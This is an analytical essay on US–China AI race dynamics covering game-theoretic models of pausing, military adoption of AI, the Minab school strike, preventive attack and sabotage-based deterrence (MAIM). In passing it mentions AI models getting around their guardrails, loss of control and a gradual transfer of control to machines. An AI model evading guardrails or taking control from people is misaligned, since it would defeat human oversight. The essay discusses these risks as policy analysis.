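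Even when pacing is an equilibrium, companies may already be too far ahead of safety work for a pause to be worthwhile to them. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, and companies give up growth while they wait. With a hazard of 0.1 and future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, two tied companies will pause only if safety work can catch up with them in less than about 3.2 years.

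The players in the model are companies that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They point out that pacing would be easier if the players also counted the harm a disaster does to society. Governments have more reason than companies to count this harm, but they may also care more about relative power.

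### Hidden progress

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not see new capabilities right away. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds this delay to its analysis and finds that it makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. With the numbers above, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to about 5.8 years if the hazard is 0.1, but only about one year if it is 0.06. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

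In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, information could raise the risk because it gave some teams a reason to gamble and their rivals had no chance to respond. In a continuing race, however, a company that expects its rival to notice and respond has less reason to speed up. It helps to know whether a rival has sped up, but knowing exactly how strong it is can be dangerous. Unfortunately, an inspector who can see whether a company has sped up can probably also see how strong it is.

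Faster detection isn't always better, even in a continuing race. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops can never restart. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival were standing still. If detection is very slow, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. At speeds in between, a company may keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, because each would prefer to stop second.

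Fudenberg and Koh then let each company doubt whether its rival is rational or will never stop whatever happens. They find three levels of trust:

- If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- If it is intermediate, the companies may stop at once or race to disaster.
- If it is high, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both rivals stop early, because each then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Even faster detection restores it. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse unless the rivals also come to trust each other more.

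Trust here only means believing that a rival will act in its own interest, and enemies can believe that of each other. But in the model, a government that sees its rival as fanatical is close to the region where every equilibrium ends in disaster.

### If each side is sure the other will go ahead

Tan, in a paper first circulated in December 2025, finds no such room for restraint. The first state to deploy AGI pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If it isn't safe, both states lose *D*. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

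- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. With *I* = 1, *π* = 0.5 and *D* = 10, going first beats coming second once *V* exceeds 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". At *V* = 5, the leader expects −3.5 and the follower −5, so each hurries to deploy first despite expecting a loss. Raising *D* to 100 moves the upper limit from 12 to 102 but leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

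The algebra is right, but it compares going first only with the rival going first, and leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety research continues. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. This corresponds to the column in Abraham and colleagues' tables where the rival hurries, and where the harm from disaster also cancels out. Tan has shown how bad the racing equilibrium of a trust dilemma can be, but not that rivals must end up there.

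Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race depends on the same assumption. A frightening accident could convince each government that the other now wants to wait, but the model does not include such a change in expectations.

Tan's most useful result for relations between states is that when a government thinks its rival's system is less safe than its own, the more it fears disaster, the more it hurries. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. With *D* = 10, preventing the rival from going first is worth an extra 1 to it, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would go first however small the prize. Hostile governments are probably more inclined to think each other careless, and contact between their safety researchers might correct that belief where it is false.

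Sharing the prize would also help. With the original numbers, guaranteeing the loser a quarter of *V* raises the value at which states rush to deploy from 2 to 4. A share of about 45 percent raises it to 22, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two states combined. This only works if the loser believes the promise, which is hard to imagine between enemies.

### How afraid leaders have to be

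Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan because, in their model, a state that pauses and still wins causes no disaster. Pausing therefore does some good even when the rival races.

In their formulas, whether states pause also depends heavily on uncertainty about the technology. For equal states with the most to lose from defeat, a mutual pause becomes possible once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 0.8. The threshold at which each side pauses whatever the other does falls from 8.9 to about 2.2, because sprinting no longer makes a win nearly certain. A lead makes the state behind less willing to pause. If the frontrunner's lead is a third larger than the advantage a state gains by racing, the laggard will join a mutual pause only if it puts the harm from a catastrophe above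 about 3.6 times the value of a safe win, compared with 1.6 for an equal.

Roussel and colleagues think leaders' fear is growing. They point to statements by prominent researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that November. These examples show that the worry has spread, but not that the leaders who would decide on a pause fear a catastrophe more than they want to win. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which points the other way. On the Chinese side, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping referred to the risk of losing control of AI, though its author is unsure what to make of the speech.

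### What better relations would change

Good relations can make each government more confident that the other will hold back, which matters when both racing and restraint are equilibria. They can also help governments detect cheating sooner, since governments on good terms are more likely to let each other's inspectors in. And they may make leaders more patient. A government that expects a war within five years has little reason to care about the rewards of restraint in fifteen. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, patience favors pacing if the hazard rises as capabilities pull further ahead of safety, but doesn't change the cutoffs if the hazard is constant.

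The hazard comes from the technology, so relations between the two sides can affect it only indirectly, for instance if their researchers work together and make faster progress on safety. In the example above, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve both cutoffs, to 0.025 and 0.075, so a smaller hazard would be enough to make pacing possible or to rule racing out.

If the players in that model are states, less rivalry can make restraint harder. If better relations only make a rival's progress less harmful, so that *β* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while *α* stays at 0.3, racing together becomes more attractive and the hazard needed for pacing rises from 0.05 to 0.10. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, lower enmity never raises the risk, because players there take risks to avoid a rival's victory. If better relations also make a state's own lead less valuable, so that *α* falls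 to 0.2, pacing is possible from a hazard of 0.05, as before, and the hazard that rules out racing drops from 0.15 to 0.10. Diplomacy would therefore have to reduce both what each government hopes to gain from being ahead and its fear of falling behind.

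## How worsening relations speed up AI development

In the race models, hostility is a number that changes how much risk each side takes. In practice, hostility affects risk through many separate decisions, such as what researchers share, which safety rules legislators pass and how soon generals accept a new system. A breakdown in relations between the United States and China would probably push all of these decisions toward haste. There are examples of each from 2025 and 2026, but it is often hard to tell whether rivalry caused them.

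### Assuming the worst

Jervis argues that the danger of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

| | Defenders have the advantage | Attackers have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming each other | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression pays |
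| States can't tell them apart | Arming alarms rivals, but attacking is still hard | Most dangerous: arming alarms rivals, and striking first pays |

Defensive AI usually looks much like offensive AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military systems often work identically, so a government would have to pry into a rival's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

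Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage depends on the kind of attack. In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that AI will ever allow a reliable disarming strike on a nuclear power, so invading one would remain extremely dangerous. Hacking may favor the attacker more. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection by Chinese scholars, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that AI is making sophisticated cyberattacks easier and that governments may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

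Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in computer code, gave the US and Chinese governments reason to worry in 2026. A state could use such a model to repair its own networks or to break into a rival's. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former US defense official, who wrote that China was "already racing to build and acquire these AI capabilities". On June 2, President Trump called for a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and repair weaknesses together. As the theory predicts, Americans responded to a capability they assumed China would soon have. It is less clear what Chinese officials thought of Mythos or the American response.

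Qi Haotian, who writes on military AI in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes such a spiral between the two armed forces, in which each new deployment puts pressure on the other side, which then spends as much or more to catch up. But Qi thinks it is "not simply" a security dilemma, because both countries also want to change the balance in their own favor. If Qi is right, reassurance can solve only part of the problem, since a state that wants an advantage will keep competing after it stops being afraid. This is one scholar's judgment, not a record of what Chinese planners decided, so the case for this step in the argument rests more on theory than on documents.

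### Keeping research secret

Hostile governments also cut the links through which researchers learn from each other. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a prominent research institute, on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed organizations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that this complicated cooperation between the US and China. They think leaving Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that governments set up to test AI, also made cooperation less likely.

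This step has weaker evidence than any of the others. The decisions closed some channels, but nobody seems to have measured how much safety knowledge they blocked, and other channels stayed open. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, and Chinese companies still release models that anyone can study.

Companies also have their own reasons for secrecy. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recall in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. Competition would have given it good reason for secrecy even if every other AI company were American.

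Tomasik replied to the worry about secrecy by arguing that secrecy slows capabilities as well as safety, but recent experience suggests that it doesn't slow capabilities much. DeepSeek matched o1's approach only four months after o1 appeared. Arbel and Tokson explain that this was because the release itself showed competitors that the idea worked. Companies can also train their models on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

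Secrecy probably hinders the spread of safety research more than the spread of capability advances. A competitor can see that a new model is cleverer, but not which tests its developer ran before release or what dangerous behavior they uncovered. It also has less reason to steal a precaution that would only delay its own product. Secrecy may therefore reduce safety more than it slows development, although that could change if progress came to depend on manufacturing skill. Arbel and Tokson point out that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades.

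### A larger part for soldiers and spies

The US Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a January 2026 memo setting out a new strategy for the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Secretary Pete Hegseth promised leading AI models to all three million of its civilian and military staff. He also told its buyers to insist on models free from company policies that limit lawful military uses (Department of War, 2026).

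That demand soon led to a confrontation. In February, Anthropic asked the department not to use Claude to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth punished the company for insisting on these limits by declaring it a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and the military recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. The quarrel was about who decides how the military uses AI, though, and could have happened without any Chinese rival.

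Military demand can also protect a company from other parts of the government or from the courts. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the Trump administration defended Elon Musk's data center in a federal lawsuit in June 2026 by pointing to the use of his AI model Grok in strikes on Iran.

Security agencies now play a larger part in AI, but they don't always make it less safe. Trump's June 2 order authorized the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, to decide which models are advanced enough to need special attention. Developers can then voluntarily submit those models for government review before release. According to Klare, the change followed the arrival of Mythos and reports of AI models getting around their guardrails. Fear of foreign hackers had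 given the government a reason to look for flaws before release, and an intelligence agency was the natural place to do it.

### "The other side will not stop"

American politicians and companies have repeatedly cited China to argue against safety rules. This is the best documented of the steps. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the decision by pointing to DeepSeek's new R1 model, and complained that Biden had restricted American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". In May, Senator Ted Cruz argued against European-style regulation, saying the United States had to out-innovate China. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

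Companies make the same case. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules, Transformer reports. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concludes that arms-race talk has come mainly from people with industry motives since the mid-2010s.

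This evidence shows that people make the argument, but not that it decides votes. In 2025 industry groups cited the race to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Legislators also hear that rules stifle innovation or that 50 sets of state laws would be unworkable, and these arguments would still apply if relations with China were friendly.

The argument that safety rules would make America lose the race with China is weaker than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* maintains that the rules would have too small an effect to matter, and that it isn't even clear which side they would help. The effect depends largely on the type of rule. Chinese models are several months behind, so a rule that delayed every American release by two weeks would shorten the American lead by two weeks in total. A rule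 that slowed research by a tenth would shorten it by more than a month every year, until the lead disappeared. Most testing requirements look more like the first kind.

### Fielding AI sooner

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth is unusually open about giving up care for speed. Military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, he wrote, and "therefore speed wins." Under the memo, the Department of War should be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by law, including requirements for testing and certification. In a speech quoted by Air University, the US Air Force's education center, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

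The memo's most quoted claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Arbel and Tokson take "alignment" to mean alignment between humans and AI, but Hegseth doesn't define the word and may have meant agreement among the department's offices. Either way, he tells officials to accept more risk because of competition with unnamed "adversaries".

This is strong evidence of what the department's leader wanted, but weaker evidence of what the armed forces then did. Five months later, a presidential memorandum still called for rapid adoption, but added a call for "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing", to protect American troops. Commanders have a selfish reason to want reliable systems, because a faulty weapon can kill the people using it.

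Fighting may speed up AI development more than a distant rivalry does. Arbel and Tokson report that both Russia and Ukraine use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, because each values effectiveness over human judgment.

### The Iran war and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and American forces had hit more than 13,000 after 38 days. Much of the planning went through the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It helps officers identify and rank targets, then suggests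 which unit and weapon to use, and an officer can order the strike from the same screen. Maven had also included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024.

On the first morning, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing about 120 children. Counts of the total dead range from the local prosecutor's figure of 156 to more than 170 in early reports. The school stood on a former part of a military base, and American records still listed it as a military site.

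The first explanations blamed people. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that the base had probably been on a list of targets compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen in a network of systems that didn't communicate. By this account, better use of AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

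Later reports described a larger role for AI. Bloomberg reported that an unpublished Pentagon investigation found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

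These accounts are largely compatible. People failed to update a record, software may then have passed the mistake on as a recommendation, and reviewers approved it. It is still disputed whether the reviewers would have caught the mistake with more time or less trust in the software. A resolution to impeach Hegseth, described by DeCamp, points to another possible cause, his dismantling before the war of the Pentagon's system for reducing harm to civilians. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US Central Command, which ran the campaign, responded to the strike by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence.

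The war suggests that armed forces may use AI in wartime to choose targets faster than people can properly check them. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers intended while the humans struggled to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. But the war provides little evidence about whether hostility speeds up AI development, because the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 and Iran is not competing to build the most advanced models. Hegseth's memo came seven weeks before the war, but nothing in these accounts links the Minab strike to it.

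### Do companies set the pace?

Most of the haste in AI development may have little to do with governments. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to compete with one another for customers and investors, and they would presumably hurry even if China had no AI industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are running the race to AGI among themselves, with "the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification."

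Some of the rhetoric about competition with China looks like salesmanship. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million defense deal in 2022, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Even Hegseth, in his memo, attributes the military race to "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America.

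But leaders with less to gain commercially also cite the rivalry. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. Biden's government also restricted sales of advanced chips to China, a policy that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has opposed. It probably would not have done so if it talked about China only to please industry. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and says that no one meaningfully regulates either.

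The two races affect each other mainly through regulation. A company that slows down alone loses customers, but a government could slow all its companies together. If leaders refuse to do this because China might catch up, national rivalry makes AI more dangerous even if it doesn't add to the companies' own desire for speed. Similarly, Arbel and Tokson write that without a policy of racing, normal competition and development would continue, but developers would have more time for testing and safeguards.

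It is hard to know how much regulation the rivalry has prevented. The United States has also been slow to regulate social media, though there has been much less talk of a race with other countries there. Friendlier relations would therefore remove one obstacle to safety rules but leave several others in place.

### Is China racing at all?

China's official plans fit Gul's view that the country prioritizes practical uses of AI over AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an aging population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does mention general AI, but only to state that China will explore its "development paths". China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which countries adopted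 over decades without any one country winning.

Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state program to build AGI in the American style would require.

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, agrees that China's strategy documents don't use the concept of AGI, but argues that the country is on its own path to AGI, one that builds general abilities through computing networks, data and practical use. Qi writes in the same collection that neither country is willing to appear weak in military AI, and Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces.

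China's modest spending may reflect limited resources as well as its priorities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on ever larger models. China's priorities could change if chips became plentiful or if an American breakthrough alarmed its leaders.

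The evidence also comes from a few connected sources. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent of the piece in The Wire China. Secret programs wouldn't appear in published plans either, but a national project on the scale that American advocates of racing describe would be hard to hide completely, because it would need enormous data centers and a great deal of power. At the end of 2026, China is most likely competing hard in AI products and military uses, without a state-led push to build superintelligence quickly.

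### Can talk of a race start one?

If China isn't already racing to develop AI, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Tomasik raised this worry in a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk but thought the risk was small, partly because governments that considered the problem decades in advance would be more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic. Most research was also public, so a country lost little by waiting. Both reasons are weaker in 2026, when leading companies keep their methods secret and expect very powerful AI within years.

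Tomasik also saw a possible benefit in governments paying attention to AI. A race between a few states might be easier to manage than uncontrolled competition among a dozen private developers, and governments could stop private development if they became worried enough. The June 2026 order on reviewing new models is a small step in that direction.

Arbel and Tokson take the danger more seriously than Tomasik did. They call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. When the United States announces a race and invests accordingly, China sees signs of aggressive intent and invests more, which Americans then take as proof that the race was real. At least one report describes the first stage. In July 2025, just after the White House published its plan for "global dominance" in AI, the American researcher Samm Sacks attended a conference in Shanghai.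 Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark proves little, but it suggests that the argument "the other side will not stop" can work in Beijing as well as in Washington.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build this effect into a case that racing is against a country's own interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, a country is racing if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of getting to AGI before others. Supporters of racing, they write, assume four things:

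- AGI is possible soon.
- Controlling it while others don't would bring a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
- Some other country is racing, or probably will.

They first accept all four assumptions and argue that racing is still too dangerous. They list five kinds of catastrophe. Three are close to the dangers that Katzke and Futerman named (war, loss of control and a coup), and the others are a series of shocks that together bring down society and a slow transfer of control to machines. Since these dangers rest on different assumptions, a skeptic who rejects one still has to deal with the rest. Small increases add up, too. If each had a 3 percent chance of happening and racing raised it to 5 percent, the chance of at least one would go from about 14 to 23 percent, assuming that they were independent. (These percentages are invented.)

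Supporters of racing reasonably argue that slowing AI down would also slow safety work, because researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and the models may even do some of the research. This weakens the case for simply waiting, but it does much less to justify skipping tests on models that already exist.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question two of the assumptions, that AGI would bring complete domination and that others are racing. They concede that a country may be right to race if it is certain that its opponent will, but they find such certainty implausible and stress that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does. They think the world was not yet in a race to AGI in 2025. The evidence on Chinese policy supports this view, at least for governments.

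Advice not to race is harder to follow if companies determine how fast AI develops. A US president who decided not to race would change little by announcing it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would go on competing. Chinese leaders, who see American models improving every few months, might not believe the announcement. To make it believable, the government would have to limit its own companies, which fear of China makes politically difficult.

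## Fear of a decisive lead: preventive attack, deterrence and restraint

A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It is the most direct way for fear of a rival's AI to lead to war. A government might attack even if it knew exactly how strong its rival was and believed that the rival's leaders wanted peace.

### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

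War is destructive, so two governments that expect the same result from a war would both do better to agree on something close to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions, and that rational states fail to reach it for essentially two reasons. First, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. Second, both sides would prefer the bargain to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. This second reason is called the *commitment problem*. Powell (2006) argues that commitment problems can be the main cause of a war, even when neither side is hiding anything.

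Suppose a rising state and a declining one must divide something worth 100, such as influence over a region. If they fight today, each has an even chance of taking everything and loses 10 to the damage of war, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40. Both would prefer an even split, which gives them 50 each. But the rising state will soon have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it would leave its rival no more than 20. The declining state expects this, so it attacks now, when fighting still gives it an expected 40.

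The rising state would gladly promise to keep to the even split, since 50 is better than the 40 it would get from a war today. But once it was strong, it would do even better by breaking the promise.

A costlier war can remove the problem. The table shows what the declining state expects.

| Declining state's choice | War costs each side 10 | War costs each side 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fight today | 40 | 25 |
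| Wait, at best | 20 | 35 |

In this example, the declining state is sure to prefer war when the shift in power, worth 40, exceeds the war's combined cost to both sides, which is 20 in the first column and 50 in the second.

AI could quickly produce a very large shift in power. An American president who expected to have superintelligence within two years might sincerely promise China that nothing would change. Chinese leaders would still have to consider what that president, or the next one, would do once nobody could stop them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument in this way and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of commitment problems.

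### How likely is an attack?

Researchers disagree widely about how countries would respond to a rival gaining a decisive lead in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain lasting dominance without at least threatening sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

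Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reach nearly the opposite view. After examining three scenarios for RAND, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This fits the commitment problem, because a country that alone has AGI is at the height of its power and its rivals are about to rise. If the United States gets to AGI first, it may therefore be more tempted to attack than China, though Americans usually imagine China as the attacker.

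Karl Mueller, also of RAND, points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the race would lead to an attack only if it gave leaders a motive and deterrence failed. States often hate each other, but they have rarely gone to war, especially in the past 80 years. China's leaders may not even have the motive. They might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the results and use them more effectively, in which case spying would serve China better than sabotage. But Mueller also cites Japan, which attacked in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who saw a decisive defeat coming might plausibly feel the same.

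The optimists and pessimists are partly predicting different events, since hacking a laboratory is much less serious than going to war. In the numerical example, suppose the declining state keeps its 50 unless its rival gains overwhelming power and uses it, in which case it gets nothing. A war worth 40 is then attractive only if that outcome is more than 20 percent likely. A cyberattack that was certain to stop the rival's project and left the state with 48 would be attractive above 4 percent. Sabotage could therefore be fairly likely while war remained unlikely. Mueller thinks small attacks are harder to deter than large ones, because the attacker may hope to stay hidden, and he warns that a small conflict can grow into a big one.

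### Would AI give anyone a decisive advantage?

The shift in power may be smaller than people fear. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI will allow a reliable disarming strike on a nuclear power, or that it could provide a near-perfect defense against nuclear attack.

A disarming strike would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and bombers and destroying them at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, better-protected communications and new ways of delivering its weapons. Russia, for example, has responded to American missile defense by developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defenses can't stop.

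Fearon also doubts that AI-driven economic growth would change much. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He writes that a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, than like a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins.

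Fearon allows for some exceptions. Better AI could help a country seize territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital, or give it a large but temporary advantage if the AI could disable the opponent's military networks. Efforts to protect nuclear forces against AI could set off a dangerous arms race of their own. He also offers no defense against AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders.

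Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Critics had pointed out that the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that started a recursion first could turn those months into an overwhelming lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to confirm discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products.

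Recursive self-improvement would answer the objection that the two countries are close in AI, but not Fearon's objection. However clever the AI, its owner would still have to build the weapons it designed and trust them to work the first time against an enemy taking countermeasures. So Fearon's argument about conquest is stronger, but the risk of preventive attack depends on what frightened leaders believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a decisive advantage is possible but still think that rivals may fear one enough to act.

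### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. Under their plan, *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), each great power would make clear that it will disable any AI project that looks like a bid for domination. It would begin with covert interference, escalate to open cyberattacks, and attack physically only as a last resort. If every government expected this response, none would gain much by hurrying toward superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence has the attraction of slowing both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only its rival.

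According to Hendrycks and Khoja, states can already sabotage a rival's AI projects, because the most advanced AI needs enormous data centers that are hard to hide, most companies have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff based on this threat may come about by default. It gives three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But in each case the attacker was already at war with its target or far stronger than it, so none of them shows how two equals would behave if each could sabotage the other. North Korea also built nuclear weapons despite the attacks.

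MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but it works quite differently. Neither superpower dared to strike first because the other could have struck back. MAIM relies on striking first, which is why Mazarr says it inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

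Critics have raised several objections:

- *Nobody can see clearly enough.* AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous, but say it is a danger of any race to superintelligence.
- *There is no clear line.* Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which had one. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the line. They add that vagueness can also deter: American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tried to find out by taking down the power grid.
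- *The threat doesn't cost enough.* Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that giving up an AI program costs a country about as much as having it destroyed. If so, a government with even a small chance of getting through might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would also have to pay for heavy protection and face further escalation.
- *The threat isn't believable.* Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

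*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of superintelligence, draws on general deterrence theory and concludes that the plan doesn't yet meet the conditions for stability.

The proposed line is a serious weakness because the recursion may have no clear starting point. AI already helps to build its successors, and its share of the work could grow gradually until people were doing almost none of it. Two hostile governments would probably disagree about whether the recursion had begun. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's every move. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became well protected against covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

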